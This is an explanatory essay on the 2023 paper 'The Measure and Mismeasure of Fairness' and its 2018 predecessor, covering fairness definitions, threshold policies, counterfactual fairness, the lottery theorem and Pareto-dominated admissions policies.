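# "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" (2023) by Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors

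## From the 2018 review to the 2023 paper

Banks, courts and hospitals base decisions partly on statistical models that estimate how likely a borrower is to default, a defendant to reoffend or a patient to have a disease. The field of fair machine learning studies whether such decisions are equitable. Many of its researchers have worked on formal definitions of fairness that a programmer can test for or build into an algorithm. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that enforcing the best-known definitions typically makes decisions worse, and that the people harmed often belong to the groups the definitions are meant to help. They want designers to weigh the consequences of a decision rule directly.

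The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (volume 24, number 312) and runs to 117 pages, with long proofs in the appendices. Sam Corbett-Davies, Johann Gaebler, Hamed Nilforoshan, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel built it out of two earlier texts. The first is an August 2018 review with the same main title, in which Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) wrote up material from tutorials they had given at two conferences that year. The second is *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning on definitions of fairness that rest on cause and effect. All five except Corbett-Davies wrote it. Citations to the 2018 and 2023 versions of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* therefore refer to rather different papers.

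The debate began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. They found that in Broward County, Florida, it had a higher false positive rate for Black than for White defendants, meaning that among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had flagged a larger share of the Black defendants. The developers replied that this was the wrong test, and that COMPAS passed the right one because its predictions came true equally often for both races. Other researchers then proved that several such criteria cannot all hold at once when groups reoffend at different rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel took these results to show mainly that several flawed criteria conflict with each other, whereas many people thought they meant that society must give up one good kind of fairness to get another.

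In 2023 the authors conceded that some of their arguments were five years old and that the field had grown more sceptical of the formal definitions. They thought the message still worth repeating, and cited a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

### Notation and definitions

X is everything the decision maker can observe about a person, such as age, body mass index and race. It includes the protected attribute A, a trait such as race or gender on which the law restricts decisions. The decision D is 1 if, for example, a patient is screened or a student is admitted, and 0 otherwise. The authors call D = 1 the "positive" decision without implying that anyone would welcome it. A decision policy is a rule d(x) that gives the probability of the positive decision for a person with traits x. If that probability is between 0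 and 1, the decision is made by lottery. Y is the outcome, equal to 1 if, for example, the patient has diabetes. The risk r(x) is the probability that Y = 1 for someone with traits x.

Demographic parity requires D to be independent of A. In the diabetes case, doctors would have to screen the same proportion of every racial group. Equal false positive rates require D to be independent of A only among people with Y = 0, so doctors would have to screen people without diabetes at the same rate whatever their race. The authors call both requirements forms of classification parity, which requires some measure computed from decisions and outcomes to be equal across groups. Requiring equal false negative rates or equal precision (the share of positive decisions that turn out to be right) is also a form of classification parity.

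Blinding concerns a policy's inputs. The definition splits a person's traits into a protected part a and an unprotected part x_u. A policy is blind if d(x_u, a) = d(x_u, a′) for any two groups a and a′, so changing only the entry for race never changes the decision. The 2018 review called this by its legal term, anti-classification.

A risk score s is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group: Pr(Y = 1 | s, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | s). For example, if a credit score is calibrated and 10% of White applicants with a given score default, then 10% of Black applicants with that score also default.

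### Where the cut-off comes from

Against these definitions the authors set an ordinary calculation of costs and benefits. Let v(1) be the net benefit of the positive decision, compared with the negative one, for a person with Y = 1, and let v(0) be the same quantity for a person with Y = 0. The expected benefit for someone with traits x is then

u(x) = r(x) · v(1) + [1 − r(x)] · v(0).

If v(1) is larger than v(0), a little algebra shows that u(x) is above zero exactly when

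r(x) > v(0) / [v(0) − v(1)].

The right-hand side is a cut-off t that is the same for everyone, and the best policy gives the positive decision to everyone whose risk exceeds it. The authors call this a threshold policy.

In the diabetes case, a blood test has a cost c for whoever takes it, counting money, discomfort and time off work. Its benefit B, early treatment, goes only to patients who have the disease. So v(0) = −c and v(1) = B − c, and the formula simplifies to a cut-off of t = c/B. If B is 50 times c, doctors should screen everyone with a risk above 2%. Since testing one patient takes nothing away from another, the policy that is best for each patient is also best for the population.

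This rule assumes that everyone faces the same costs and benefits, that there are enough tests, and that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else. If costs differ between people, the authors would screen those with a positive expected benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel had derived the same kind of rule in 2018 for judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. The cut-off there is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime, so if the benefit is twice the cost, the judge detains people with at least a 50% risk.

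A jailed defendant bears the burden of detention while other people benefit. The 2018 review addressed this with an empirical premise, that victims of violent crime mostly know their attackers, so the burdens and benefits fall largely within one community. A critic can dispute that premise, and can also ask why a defendant should count his neighbours' safety as his own gain. The 2023 paper's diabetes example doesn't need the premise, because the same patient bears the burden of the test and benefits from it. The change of example makes the argument much stronger but also narrower.

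### Why one standard gives unequal error rates

A single cut-off for everyone will generally fail the parity tests. To show this, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using data on about 15,000 American adults aged 18 to 70 from a national health survey. The disease is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%). Following a published proposal, they set the cut-off at a 1.5% risk for everyone. Doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, which violates demographic parity. The false positive rates are 79% and 67%, so the cut-off also fails the test of equal false positive rates.

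Doctors could equalize the screening rates at 75% by setting the risk cut-off at 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. But this would leave some people in both groups worse off and no one better off. An Asian American patient with a 2% risk would miss a test worth having, and a White American patient with a 1.2% risk would take one that isn't. Everyone else would get the same decision as before.

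Economists and statisticians call the underlying problem inframarginality. A decision maker's standard is visible at the margin, in how they treat people whose risk is close to the cut-off. A false positive rate includes everyone without the disease, even people so far above or below the cut-off that no reasonable change of standard would affect their treatment. The rate therefore depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group, and two groups held to the same standard will have different rates if their risk distributions differ. Better predictors cannot in general remove the difference, because a group's average risk equals the share of the group that has the disease, whichever traits the model uses. Groups with different disease rates must therefore have different risk distributions.

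Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the point in the 2018 review with data from Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They supposed a detention cut-off of 25%, which amounts to being willing to jail four people to prevent one more violent crime. They calculated that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to change the cut-off to 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White defendants.

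Those two figures appear to be swapped. Under a common cut-off, Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, so equalising the rates means detaining fewer of them, which requires a higher cut-off for them. The authors' commentary fits this reading, since they go on to say that White defendants face too strict a standard and that Black communities suffer from one that is too lenient. The passage makes sense if the cut-off is 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants, because judges would then jail White defendants who pose little risk and release Black defendants whose crimes, if the premise about victims holds, fall mostly on other Black people. The apparent swap doesn't undermine the argument, but it matters to anyone quoting the figures.

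The review has two more demonstrations that a false positive rate is a poor guide to fairness. One shows that requiring equal false positive rates can reward a designer for discarding information. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made their own predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk with high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rate fell, but it matched the rate for White defendants only once the scores had become nearly useless. By then, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender had dropped from 76% to 57%, where 50% is guessing.

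The other demonstration is a thought experiment in which prosecutors begin to charge minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people, and judges release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. More harmless people are arrested but no more are jailed, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. By this measure the policy makes the system fairer, even though it arguably hurts the Black community.

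Theorem 9 of the 2023 paper states the general claim mathematically. It covers group risk distributions with densities, meaning that risk is spread smoothly, with no lumps of people at exactly one value. For any cut-off strictly between 0 and 1, and for almost every set of such distributions, no policy that maximises utility satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. If traits and outcomes could take only finitely many combinations, each possible population would be a point in a geometric figure, and "almost every" would mean that the exceptions took up none of its volume. The theorem uses an extension of this idea to infinite-dimensional spaces.

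The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because two continuous quantities are normally exactly equal only by coincidence, and a tiny shift in one group's risks will make them unequal. The proof also doesn't show how large the gap will be. The authors say in a footnote that the spirit of their critique extends to rules that tolerate a small difference between groups, but the argument against those rules has to rest on figures from each case, like 81% and 69%.

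### The case against blinding

Leaving race out of a diabetes model misstates patients' risk because Asian patients have the disease more often than White patients of similar age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index blends the two groups, so it underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a nominal cut-off of 1.5% on the race-blind score works like a cut-off of about 1% for White patients and about 3% for Asian patients. Demographic parity, which equalises screening rates, required cut-offs of 1% for White patients and 2.2% for Asian patients. In this example, both approaches lower the cut-off for White patients and raise it for Asian patients, and ignoring race raises it further.

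The second example is gender and COMPAS, whose scores do not take the defendant's gender into account. In many jurisdictions women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a gender-blind score overstates their risk. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel reported that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with that score more than 60% of the time. In the 2023 version the figures are about 55% and 65%. The conclusion is the same with either pair of figures, because in both versions a woman with a score of seven reoffends about as often as a man with a score of five, and this two-point gap holds across the whole scale. A judge who applies one cut-off to these scores therefore holds women to a harsher standard. A judge who took gender into account could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety.

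The 2018 review cites Wisconsin, where courts already use separate risk tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016, reasoning that it makes the estimates more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

Many critics of algorithms also want designers to remove proxies, which are unprotected traits that stand in for race or gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that nearly every useful predictor correlates with group membership to some degree, which makes "proxy" very hard to define. They also saw little point in searching for proxies if a fair decision sometimes requires the protected trait itself.

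Theorem 10 shows that no blind policy maximises utility when two conditions both hold. The first is that the protected attribute adds predictive information, so that full risk estimates vary by more than some fixed amount among people with the same blinded estimate. The second is that there are people with risks all around the cut-off.

The proof concerns people whose blinded risk is just above the cut-off. Blinded risk is the average of their full risks, so some of them must have a full risk above the cut-off. Others must be below it, because a quantity between 0 and 1 that varies by a given amount must fall well below its average somewhere. So some people match on every unprotected trait but belong on opposite sides of the cut-off. A blind policy has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about some of them.

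Corbett-Davies and his co-authors note that, in practice, the loss from blinding "is not always as large as one might expect". They also grant that blinding's legal, political and social benefits may outweigh the loss in some cases. Race-specific medical scores could encourage false ideas about inherent differences between races. Gender-specific scores in court could make defendants feel that the law holds them to different standards. Some statutes forbid such scores outright. Theorem 10 counts only the benefits and drawbacks of the decision itself, so it leaves out wider effects such as a hospital losing its patients' trust.

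### What changed between the versions

| | Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018 | Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions under review | Three: anti-classification, classification parity, calibration | Two families: limits on how decisions affect disparities, and limits on how protected attributes affect decisions |
| Calibration | A definition in its own right | A topic within the discussion of blinding |
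| Main examples | Pretrial detention | Diabetes screening and college admissions |
| Support for the argument | A derivation of the threshold rule, data and hypothetical cases | The same kinds of evidence, plus theorems with proofs |
| Advice | "Treat similarly risky people similarly" | Choose openly among trade-offs |

The two families can include the causal definitions from the 2022 paper, some of which belong to each family. Calibration is no longer a separate category because the authors came to see it as part of the same issue as blinding. A model that is allowed to use group membership will be calibrated if its estimates are good, while a model that isn't will typically be miscalibrated, as the diabetes and COMPAS scores are.

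The biggest change is in the advice. The 2018 slogan works where people agree on what a good decision is worth and where one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else. In college admissions, places are limited, and committee members can reasonably disagree about how much academic preparation to give up for a more diverse class. One cut-off for all applicants is then only one option, and a committee might defensibly choose a different cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel knew this in 2018 and mentioned lenders who might set different standards for different groups to spread wealth more evenly over time, but they left such cases among the complications. The 2023 paper gives these disputes their own section, which contains its hardest mathematics. There the authors ask whether fairness constraints could at least help a divided committee decide.

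## Causal and counterfactual definitions of fairness

A college's decision to admit an applicant can change whether she graduates, whereas a blood test doesn't change whether a patient has diabetes. When decisions affect outcomes in this way, error rates calculated from recorded outcomes are hard to interpret. Corbett-Davies and colleagues address this with potential outcomes, a standard device in causal statistics. Y(1) is 1 if an applicant would earn a degree after the college admitted her, and Y(0) is 1 if she would earn one after a rejection, presumably somewhere else. The college observes only one of the two for each applicant.

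The causal definitions fall into the paper's two families of fairness definitions. Those that limit the effect of decisions on disparities replace the recorded outcomes in classification parity with potential outcomes. Those that limit the effect of protected attributes on decisions extend blinding to the indirect effects of race.

### Limiting the effect of decisions on disparities

Coston and colleagues proposed counterfactual predictive parity in 2020:

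Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with". Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if the college had admitted them must be the same for every race. The ordinary version would compare the shares who actually graduated, which depend on the other colleges they attended. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that sometimes no policy meets this requirement. If a college has no places, it must reject everyone, so the requirement fails if potential graduation rates differ by race.

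Counterfactual equalized odds comes from the same paper by Coston and colleagues and from a 2021 paper by Mishler and colleagues:

D ⊥ A | Y(1).

Counterfactual equalized odds requires a college to admit the same share of every race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Ordinary equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across races, based on recorded outcomes. The two definitions differ, for example, over a rejected applicant who drops out of another college but would have graduated from this one. The ordinary definition treats her rejection as correct because she is recorded as not graduating, while the counterfactual definition treats it as a mistake.

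Imai and Jiang's conditional principal fairness (also from 2020) uses both potential outcomes:

D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), W.

Under conditional principal fairness, applicants fall into four groups: those who would graduate whether or not they are admitted, those who would graduate only if admitted, those who would graduate only if rejected, and those who would never graduate. Among applicants in the same group with the same W, a chosen summary of their traits, admission rates must be equal across races. Unlike equalized odds, this condition separates applicants who would graduate only if admitted from those who would graduate either way. If W contains no information, the condition is called principal fairness.

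For diabetes screening, Y(0) and Y(1) are always equal, so these causal definitions reduce to their ordinary relatives.

### Limiting the effect of race on decisions

A blind admissions policy treats a Black and a White applicant with the same test score alike, but race may already have affected the score through schooling. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a condition that covers this route too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write it as

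E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X],

where D(a′) is the decision a person would have received if her protected attribute had been a′, including everything that would have followed from the change. In conference slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues picture three majority applicants who each scored 95. Had they belonged to the minority, with fewer educational opportunities, they would have scored 80, 85 and 90. Counterfactual fairness compares the college's treatment of majority applicants at 95 with its treatment of minority applicants at 80, 85 and 90. Blinding compares 95 with 95.

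Kusner and colleagues show with a car insurer that the two can conflict. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone is blind to race and still overcharges them. In a linear version, colour is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness. A regression on both colour and race gives

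(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The race term cancels race's contribution to car colour, so the insurer has to use race in order to avoid charging for it.

Path-specific fairness allows some of race's effects and forbids others. Zhang and colleagues, Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa, and Wu and colleagues developed versions of it between 2017 and 2019. The condition is

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W],

where Π is a chosen set of causal routes from race to the decision, and D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision if race had changed along those routes only. If Π contains every route and W is all of X, this is counterfactual fairness.

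Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s show why someone might leave a causal route out of a definition of fairness. Women had a lower admission rate than men and tended to apply to more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues find the gap acceptable if the choice of course was really the applicant's own. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in this example and without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Berkeley would therefore violate counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike, but it would then satisfy a path-specific version that leaves out the route through course choice.

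### One path, step by step

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate path-specific fairness with a diagram of college admissions. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect her preparation for college and her test score. Preparation also affects the score. The college sees only race and the score, and uses both to decide whether to admit her. Whether she graduates depends on her preparation and the admissions decision.

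A committee might accept race influencing decisions through preparation but object to the route race → education → test score → decision, which could reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. To calculate the counterfactual for that route, one changes the applicant's race, keeps everything personal to her fixed, and lets the change take effect only through the arrows on that route.

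In this invented example, an applicant belongs to group 1. Education is 4 for group 1 and 6 for group 0, plus a personal bonus of 1. Preparation is 5 × education + 5. The test score is 20 + 4 × education + preparation. The college admits members of group 1 who score at least 75 and members of group 0 who score at least 85.

| | Actual race | Race changed on the chosen route | Race changed on every route |
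|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Preparation | 25 + 5 = 30 | 30 | 35 + 5 = 40 |
| Test score | 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 | 20 + 28 + 30 = 78 | 20 + 28 + 40 = 88 |
| Cut-off | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| Decision | Reject | Admit | Admit |

In the middle column, preparation stays at 30 because the arrow from education to preparation is not on the route. The cut-off stays at 75 because the direct arrow from race to the decision is not on it either. One reversed decision alone doesn't violate the definition, which compares averages over everyone with the same W.

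### Why counterfactual fairness can force a lottery

Theorem 11 of the 2023 paper shows that, when W is all of X, these requirements can leave the college with almost nothing to decide on. The argument is short. Suppose there are two groups and a counterfactually fair policy, and take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 60%. She belongs to group 0. Had she belonged to group 1, she might have had any of several scores, and fairness requires that

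d(x*) = Σ d(x) · Pr(X_{a′} = x | X = x*),

where x* stands for her traits and the sum runs over group 1. So her 60% must equal an average of chances in group 1, weighted by how likely she was to end up with each score. None of those chances exceeds 60%, because 60% is the maximum. The average can only reach 60% if every one of them is 60%. If she could have had any score at all, everyone in group 1 has a 60% chance. Now take anyone else in group 0. His chance must also be an average over group 1, so it is 60% as well, and the policy is a lottery.

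The theorem assumes a finite number of trait combinations, all of which occur. An appendix covers continuous traits. Z stands for traits that race doesn't affect, and the theorem also assumes that a change of race could turn any applicant into any member of the other group with the same Z. Under these assumptions, a fair policy can depend only on Z. The admissions example has no such trait, so the policy must be a lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit by age but would have to ignore everything else. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this "a largely unintended consequence of the mathematical formalism".

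The theorem has other exceptions. If a change of race would move everyone's score by the same amount c, the college can use two cut-offs that are c points apart, because each applicant would get the same decision in either group. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors think such uniform effects are rare, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. The theorem also doesn't apply when W contains fewer traits than X. Fairness is then a requirement on averages over larger groups, and the applicant with the highest chance no longer has a separate equation. The paper has another theorem for that case.

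They also say that path-specific fairness along the single route in the table forces one lottery for everybody, but their calculation doesn't seem to support this. On that route the decision keeps the applicant's actual race, so the average in the proof is over people of her own race with other test scores, and nothing links the two groups' chances of admission. A college could satisfy the definition with a lottery that gave one group a 30% chance and the other 20%, because changing an applicant's test score would not change her chance. The college would still have to ignore test scores, so most of the criticism holds. But it could choose how diverse a class to admit, which a single lottery would not allow.

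### Does the result cover the original definition?

Kusner and colleagues also condition on everything observed. Their definition is

Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ is a prediction, X here leaves out the protected attribute, and U stands for background factors that nobody observes, such as talent. For a yes-or-no decision, equal averages and equal distributions are the same thing. The two definitions therefore agree about any rule that uses only observed traits (plus, perhaps, a random draw), and the lottery result carries over to such rules.

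The original definition is broader in one respect, because it allows Ŷ to depend on U. Changing a person's race doesn't change her U, so any function of U is fair, however finely it distinguishes between applicants. But a college can't observe talent. Kusner and colleagues offer three ways around this, and Theorem 11 has different implications for each.

The most cautious approach is to use only observed traits that the protected attribute doesn't affect, as in the age example. Kusner and colleagues warn that there may be few of these, and *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) also notes that a designer may have to throw out most or all of the features. In their own test, on survey data covering 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues had no traits left to use because they believed that race and sex affected both entrance exam scores and college grades.

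The strongest assumption is that each grade or score is a fixed effect of race and sex plus a personal remainder. The college can then subtract the fixed effect and use the remainder. The fixed effect is the constant shift that Theorem 11 exempts. A model built this way predicted first-year law school grades with a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

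Kusner and colleagues' intermediate model includes a hidden trait, "knowledge", which they infer from the student's record. The model's error was 0.929. For a new applicant, their method averages the predictions over the values of the hidden trait that fit her record. That average is again a function of observed traits, so the theorem can apply to it.

In an invented example, half of each group is talented. In group 0, 90% of talented applicants and 30% of others pass a test; in group 1, the figures are 60% and 20%. An applicant in group 0 who passes has a 75% chance of being talented, which is what the college reports. Had she been in group 1, with her test-day luck redrawn, she would have passed with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The college would then have reported 75% if she passed and 33% if she failed, or 54% on average, even though her talent is the same. The lottery result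 therefore applies to the original definition whenever an institution has to estimate hidden traits and the theorem's conditions hold.

### A premise that data can't test

The argument now depends on whether a change of race would shift people's scores predictably or scatter them. A dispute about demographic parity bears on this. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, disagreed. His *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) gives a counterexample in which each person has one score she would get in group 0 and another she would get in group 1. Both scores are normally distributed, with correlation ρ.

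Suppose a college standardises scores within each group, so that it looks only at how far a person is above or below her own group's mean. This satisfies demographic parity for any ρ. If ρ = 1, it is also counterfactually fair, because a person one standard deviation above the mean in one group would also be one standard deviation above the mean in the other. If ρ is less than 1, her counterfactual score could be anything, so the standardised score is no longer counterfactually fair. Silva's discussion ends there, but these are also the two cases of Theorem 11. The college can use group-specific cut-offs if ρ = 1, but even at ρ = 0.99 only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

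Nobody can measure ρ, because the same person is never observed in both groups. Silva says that the difference between models of this kind is "undetectable by experiment, even if the choice matters for counterfactual fairness". Corbett-Davies and colleagues are probably right that perfectly predictable effects are implausible, but neither they nor a defender of counterfactual fairness can settle the question from data. The jump between 0.99 and 1 also suggests that the lottery arises partly because the definition demands exact equality. At 0.99, group-specific cut-offs would give nearly everyone the same decision in both worlds, except for people close to a cut-off. A definition that tolerated small average violations could accept such cut-offs.

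Silva would like more work that bounds such quantities instead of assuming their values. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for recidivism scores, and separates the direct effect of race from its effect through a defendant's prior record. This method can be used to audit a score, but not to decide whom a college should admit.

### What defenders say the definition is for

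Silva's note doesn't discuss the 2022 or 2023 paper, but parts of it read like an answer to them. He describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information a predictor may use. A coin flip would satisfy it, but he sees no reason not to build the best predictor the filter allows. He also separates predictions from decisions. A college can fairly predict each applicant's first-year grades and then consider other goals when it makes offers, such as a minimum intake from some background. He says that anyone who expects the definition to deliver Pareto optimality by itself has "seriously misunderstood it".

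The point about decisions is fair, since Theorem 11 applies the condition to the admission decision itself. But the abstract of *Counterfactual Fairness* defines fairness for "a decision", and Silva concedes that using "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably creates confusion. The distinction also doesn't help much with the lottery, because the same averaging argument applies to a prediction that uses only observed traits.

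His best example has the same difficulty. Two law school applicants have equal grades, and one of them has a disability that lowers her grades. A predictor that weighs the grades each applicant would get with and without the disability will rank the disabled applicant at least as high, which seems right. But the school needs to know what her grades would have been without the disability. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) explicitly states a similar condition, that a simple algorithm can be both fair and accurate if it has access to the true counterfactuals. Even then, the algorithm loses some accuracy, and the amount depends on how closely the outcome is tied to the protected attribute.

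Silva himself raises a harder problem. Filtering the effects of disadvantage out of a prediction does not remove them, so a student may struggle after admission and a borrower may default. He asks whether the loan helps such a borrower. He argues that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by backing the loans with public money or making it easier to transfer between degree programmes. This is an argument about consequences, and it leaves open what a college should do without that support.

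### What does "changing a person's race" mean?

These definitions assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if someone had been of another race. The statistician Paul Holland's 1986 maxim was "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this rules out race as a cause because nobody can assign race to a person. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, and the slides for the 2022 paper call counterfactuals of race "epistemologically problematic".

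One common response, from Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. This approach works well for résumés, but in admissions it addresses a different question. If a college believed that an applicant was of another race, her test score would stay the same. Counterfactual fairness would then require only blinding, and the lottery in Theorem 11 would not follow, because that result depends on a change of race that also affects a person's schooling.

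Kusner and colleagues defend that larger kind of change. They treat "race" as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if doing all of them together is not. Sen and Wasow similarly described race in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks". Silva dismisses the objection as "an old favorite zombie".

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a different objection, that a causal model needs race to be separable from its effects. If schools, names and neighbourhoods are part of what race is, one can't change race while holding them fixed. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) respond by comparing race to colour. When a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, the thing's being red and its being crimson both explain the peck, at different levels of detail, even though one can't change the colour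 without changing the shade. Race could likewise be a high-level description of many social facts and still be a cause.

Their answer preserves the idea of race as a cause, but anyone applying these definitions must then decide what a change of race includes. A change from red to blue can involve many different shades, and a change of race can likewise stand for many different changes in a person's circumstances. Mossé and colleagues say that choosing among them takes a normative judgment, which their framework makes explicit but doesn't supply. In the admissions example, someone has to decide whether a change of race includes a different school, a different neighbourhood or different parents' incomes. Each choice implies different counterfactual test scores, and so could change which policies count as fair.

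## Why many fairness constraints give Pareto-dominated policies

An admissions committee that can't agree on how to weigh academic preparation against diversity could adopt a formal fairness rule instead. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that the best-known rules usually lead to a policy that both sides would want to change. This weakens the case for using formal definitions when people disagree about goals, which is when a defender could say they are most useful.

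Not every defender sees the definitions as arbiters. Silva says people must make value judgements before they can build a counterfactually fair model, so for him the definition expresses a judgement they have already made.

### The admissions simulation

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the causal diagram described above to simulate one million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities. Under the simulation's equations, half of the target-group applicants would graduate if admitted, compared with about two-thirds of the others.

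The committee wants a high total academic index and many target-group students. An applicant's academic index is her estimated chance of graduating if admitted. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" plots the region of all combinations of the two totals that the committee could achieve. The Pareto frontier is the edge of this region where the committee can't raise one total without lowering the other. For any policy below the frontier, some other policy does better on both goals.

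Corbett-Davies and his co-authors then worked out which combinations remain possible under counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, principal fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity. All five sets of policies lie strictly below the frontier. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness leave only a line segment, because the paper treats both as requiring a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. If path-specific fairness allows a different lottery for each group, as argued above, its region should be wider than a line but still below the frontier.

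The 2022 version of the simulation had 100,000 applicants and gave the same result. Nilforoshan and colleagues called the loss "quite stark" in some instances, citing the two fairness definitions that led to a lottery.

### What an efficient policy looks like

A simulation with invented numbers can only show what is possible, so Corbett-Davies and his co-authors also prove general results. These results assume that places are limited, so a policy is feasible if it admits no more than a fixed share of applicants on average. If the college had room for everyone, as some online courses roughly do, it could maximise both goals by admitting everyone.

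The proofs also assume that committee members agree about applicants from the same group. They may disagree about how to compare a target-group applicant with someone else, but within each group they all rank applicants in the same order. They also agree on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room. The authors call such a set of utilities consistent. Their main example is

u(x) = r(x) + λ · 1[x is in the target group], with λ ≥ 0.

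Here r(x) is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, and the last term adds λ if the applicant is in the target group. A committee member with λ = 0 cares only about the number of graduates. A committee member with λ = 0.25 would choose a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating over an applicant outside the group with a 70% chance.

A policy is Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good under every utility in the set and better under at least one. It is strongly Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is better under all of them, in which case every committee member would vote to replace it. A feasible policy only has to stay within the number of places, so the better alternative may be illegal.

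If the utilities are consistent, every Pareto-efficient policy is a multiple-threshold policy, with one cut-off per group (Proposition 15). Suppose a college admits an applicant with a 60% chance of graduating and rejects someone from the same group with an 80% chance. Swapping them would fill the same number of places and admit the same number of target-group students, but raise the expected number of graduates by 0.2. Every committee member would prefer the swap, whatever their λ. Any policy without a cut-off in each group allows such a swap, so it can't be Pareto-efficient.

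The proof swaps whole blocks of applicants. Suppose the admitted applicants below a certain mark make up 10% of the group, and the rejected applicants above it make up 20%. The college can withdraw 20% of the offers below the mark and make offers to 10% of the rejected applicants above it. Each change involves 2% of the group, so the class stays the same size but improves.

One cut-off per group is necessary for efficiency but not sufficient. A college that set a higher cut-off for the target group than for everyone else would have fewer graduates and less diversity than if it used a single cut-off.

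### Two cut-offs and three conditions

An invented example shows how fairness definitions conflict with this structure. A college has 250 places for 1,000 applicants, and half of the applicants are from the target group. In the other group, chances of graduating are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the target group, lower chances are more common. The density falls linearly to zero at 100%, so the average chance is 33%.

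| Policy | Cut-off, other group | Cut-off, target group | Target-group students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 63% | 63% | 67 | 200 |
| Equal rates for would-be graduates only | 73% | 52% | 115 | 195 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds (version with most graduates) | No clean cut-off | 53% | 110 | 190 |
| Demographic parity | 75% | 50% | 125 | 193 |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | 58% | 71% | 41 | 198 |
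| Lottery | None | None | 125 | 104 |

Choosing an efficient policy means choosing two cut-offs. The college must fill exactly 250 places, which is one condition. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among would-be graduates and among would-be dropouts, which adds two more, so the two cut-offs must satisfy three conditions.

The college can meet any two of them. With cut-offs of 73% and 52%, it fills its places and admits 47% of would-be graduates in both groups, but it admits 11% of would-be dropouts from the target group and 7% from the other. It would need cut-offs of 70% and 55% to equalise the rates for would-be dropouts, and then the rates for would-be graduates would differ.

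The college can still satisfy the definition if it gives up clean cut-offs, for example by using a lottery. Of the policies that satisfy it, the one that produces the most graduates keeps a cut-off for the target group but rejects some stronger applicants from the other group in favour of weaker ones. Proposition 15 then applies, and the policy with cut-offs of 73% and 52% gives the college both more target-group students and more graduates than this one.

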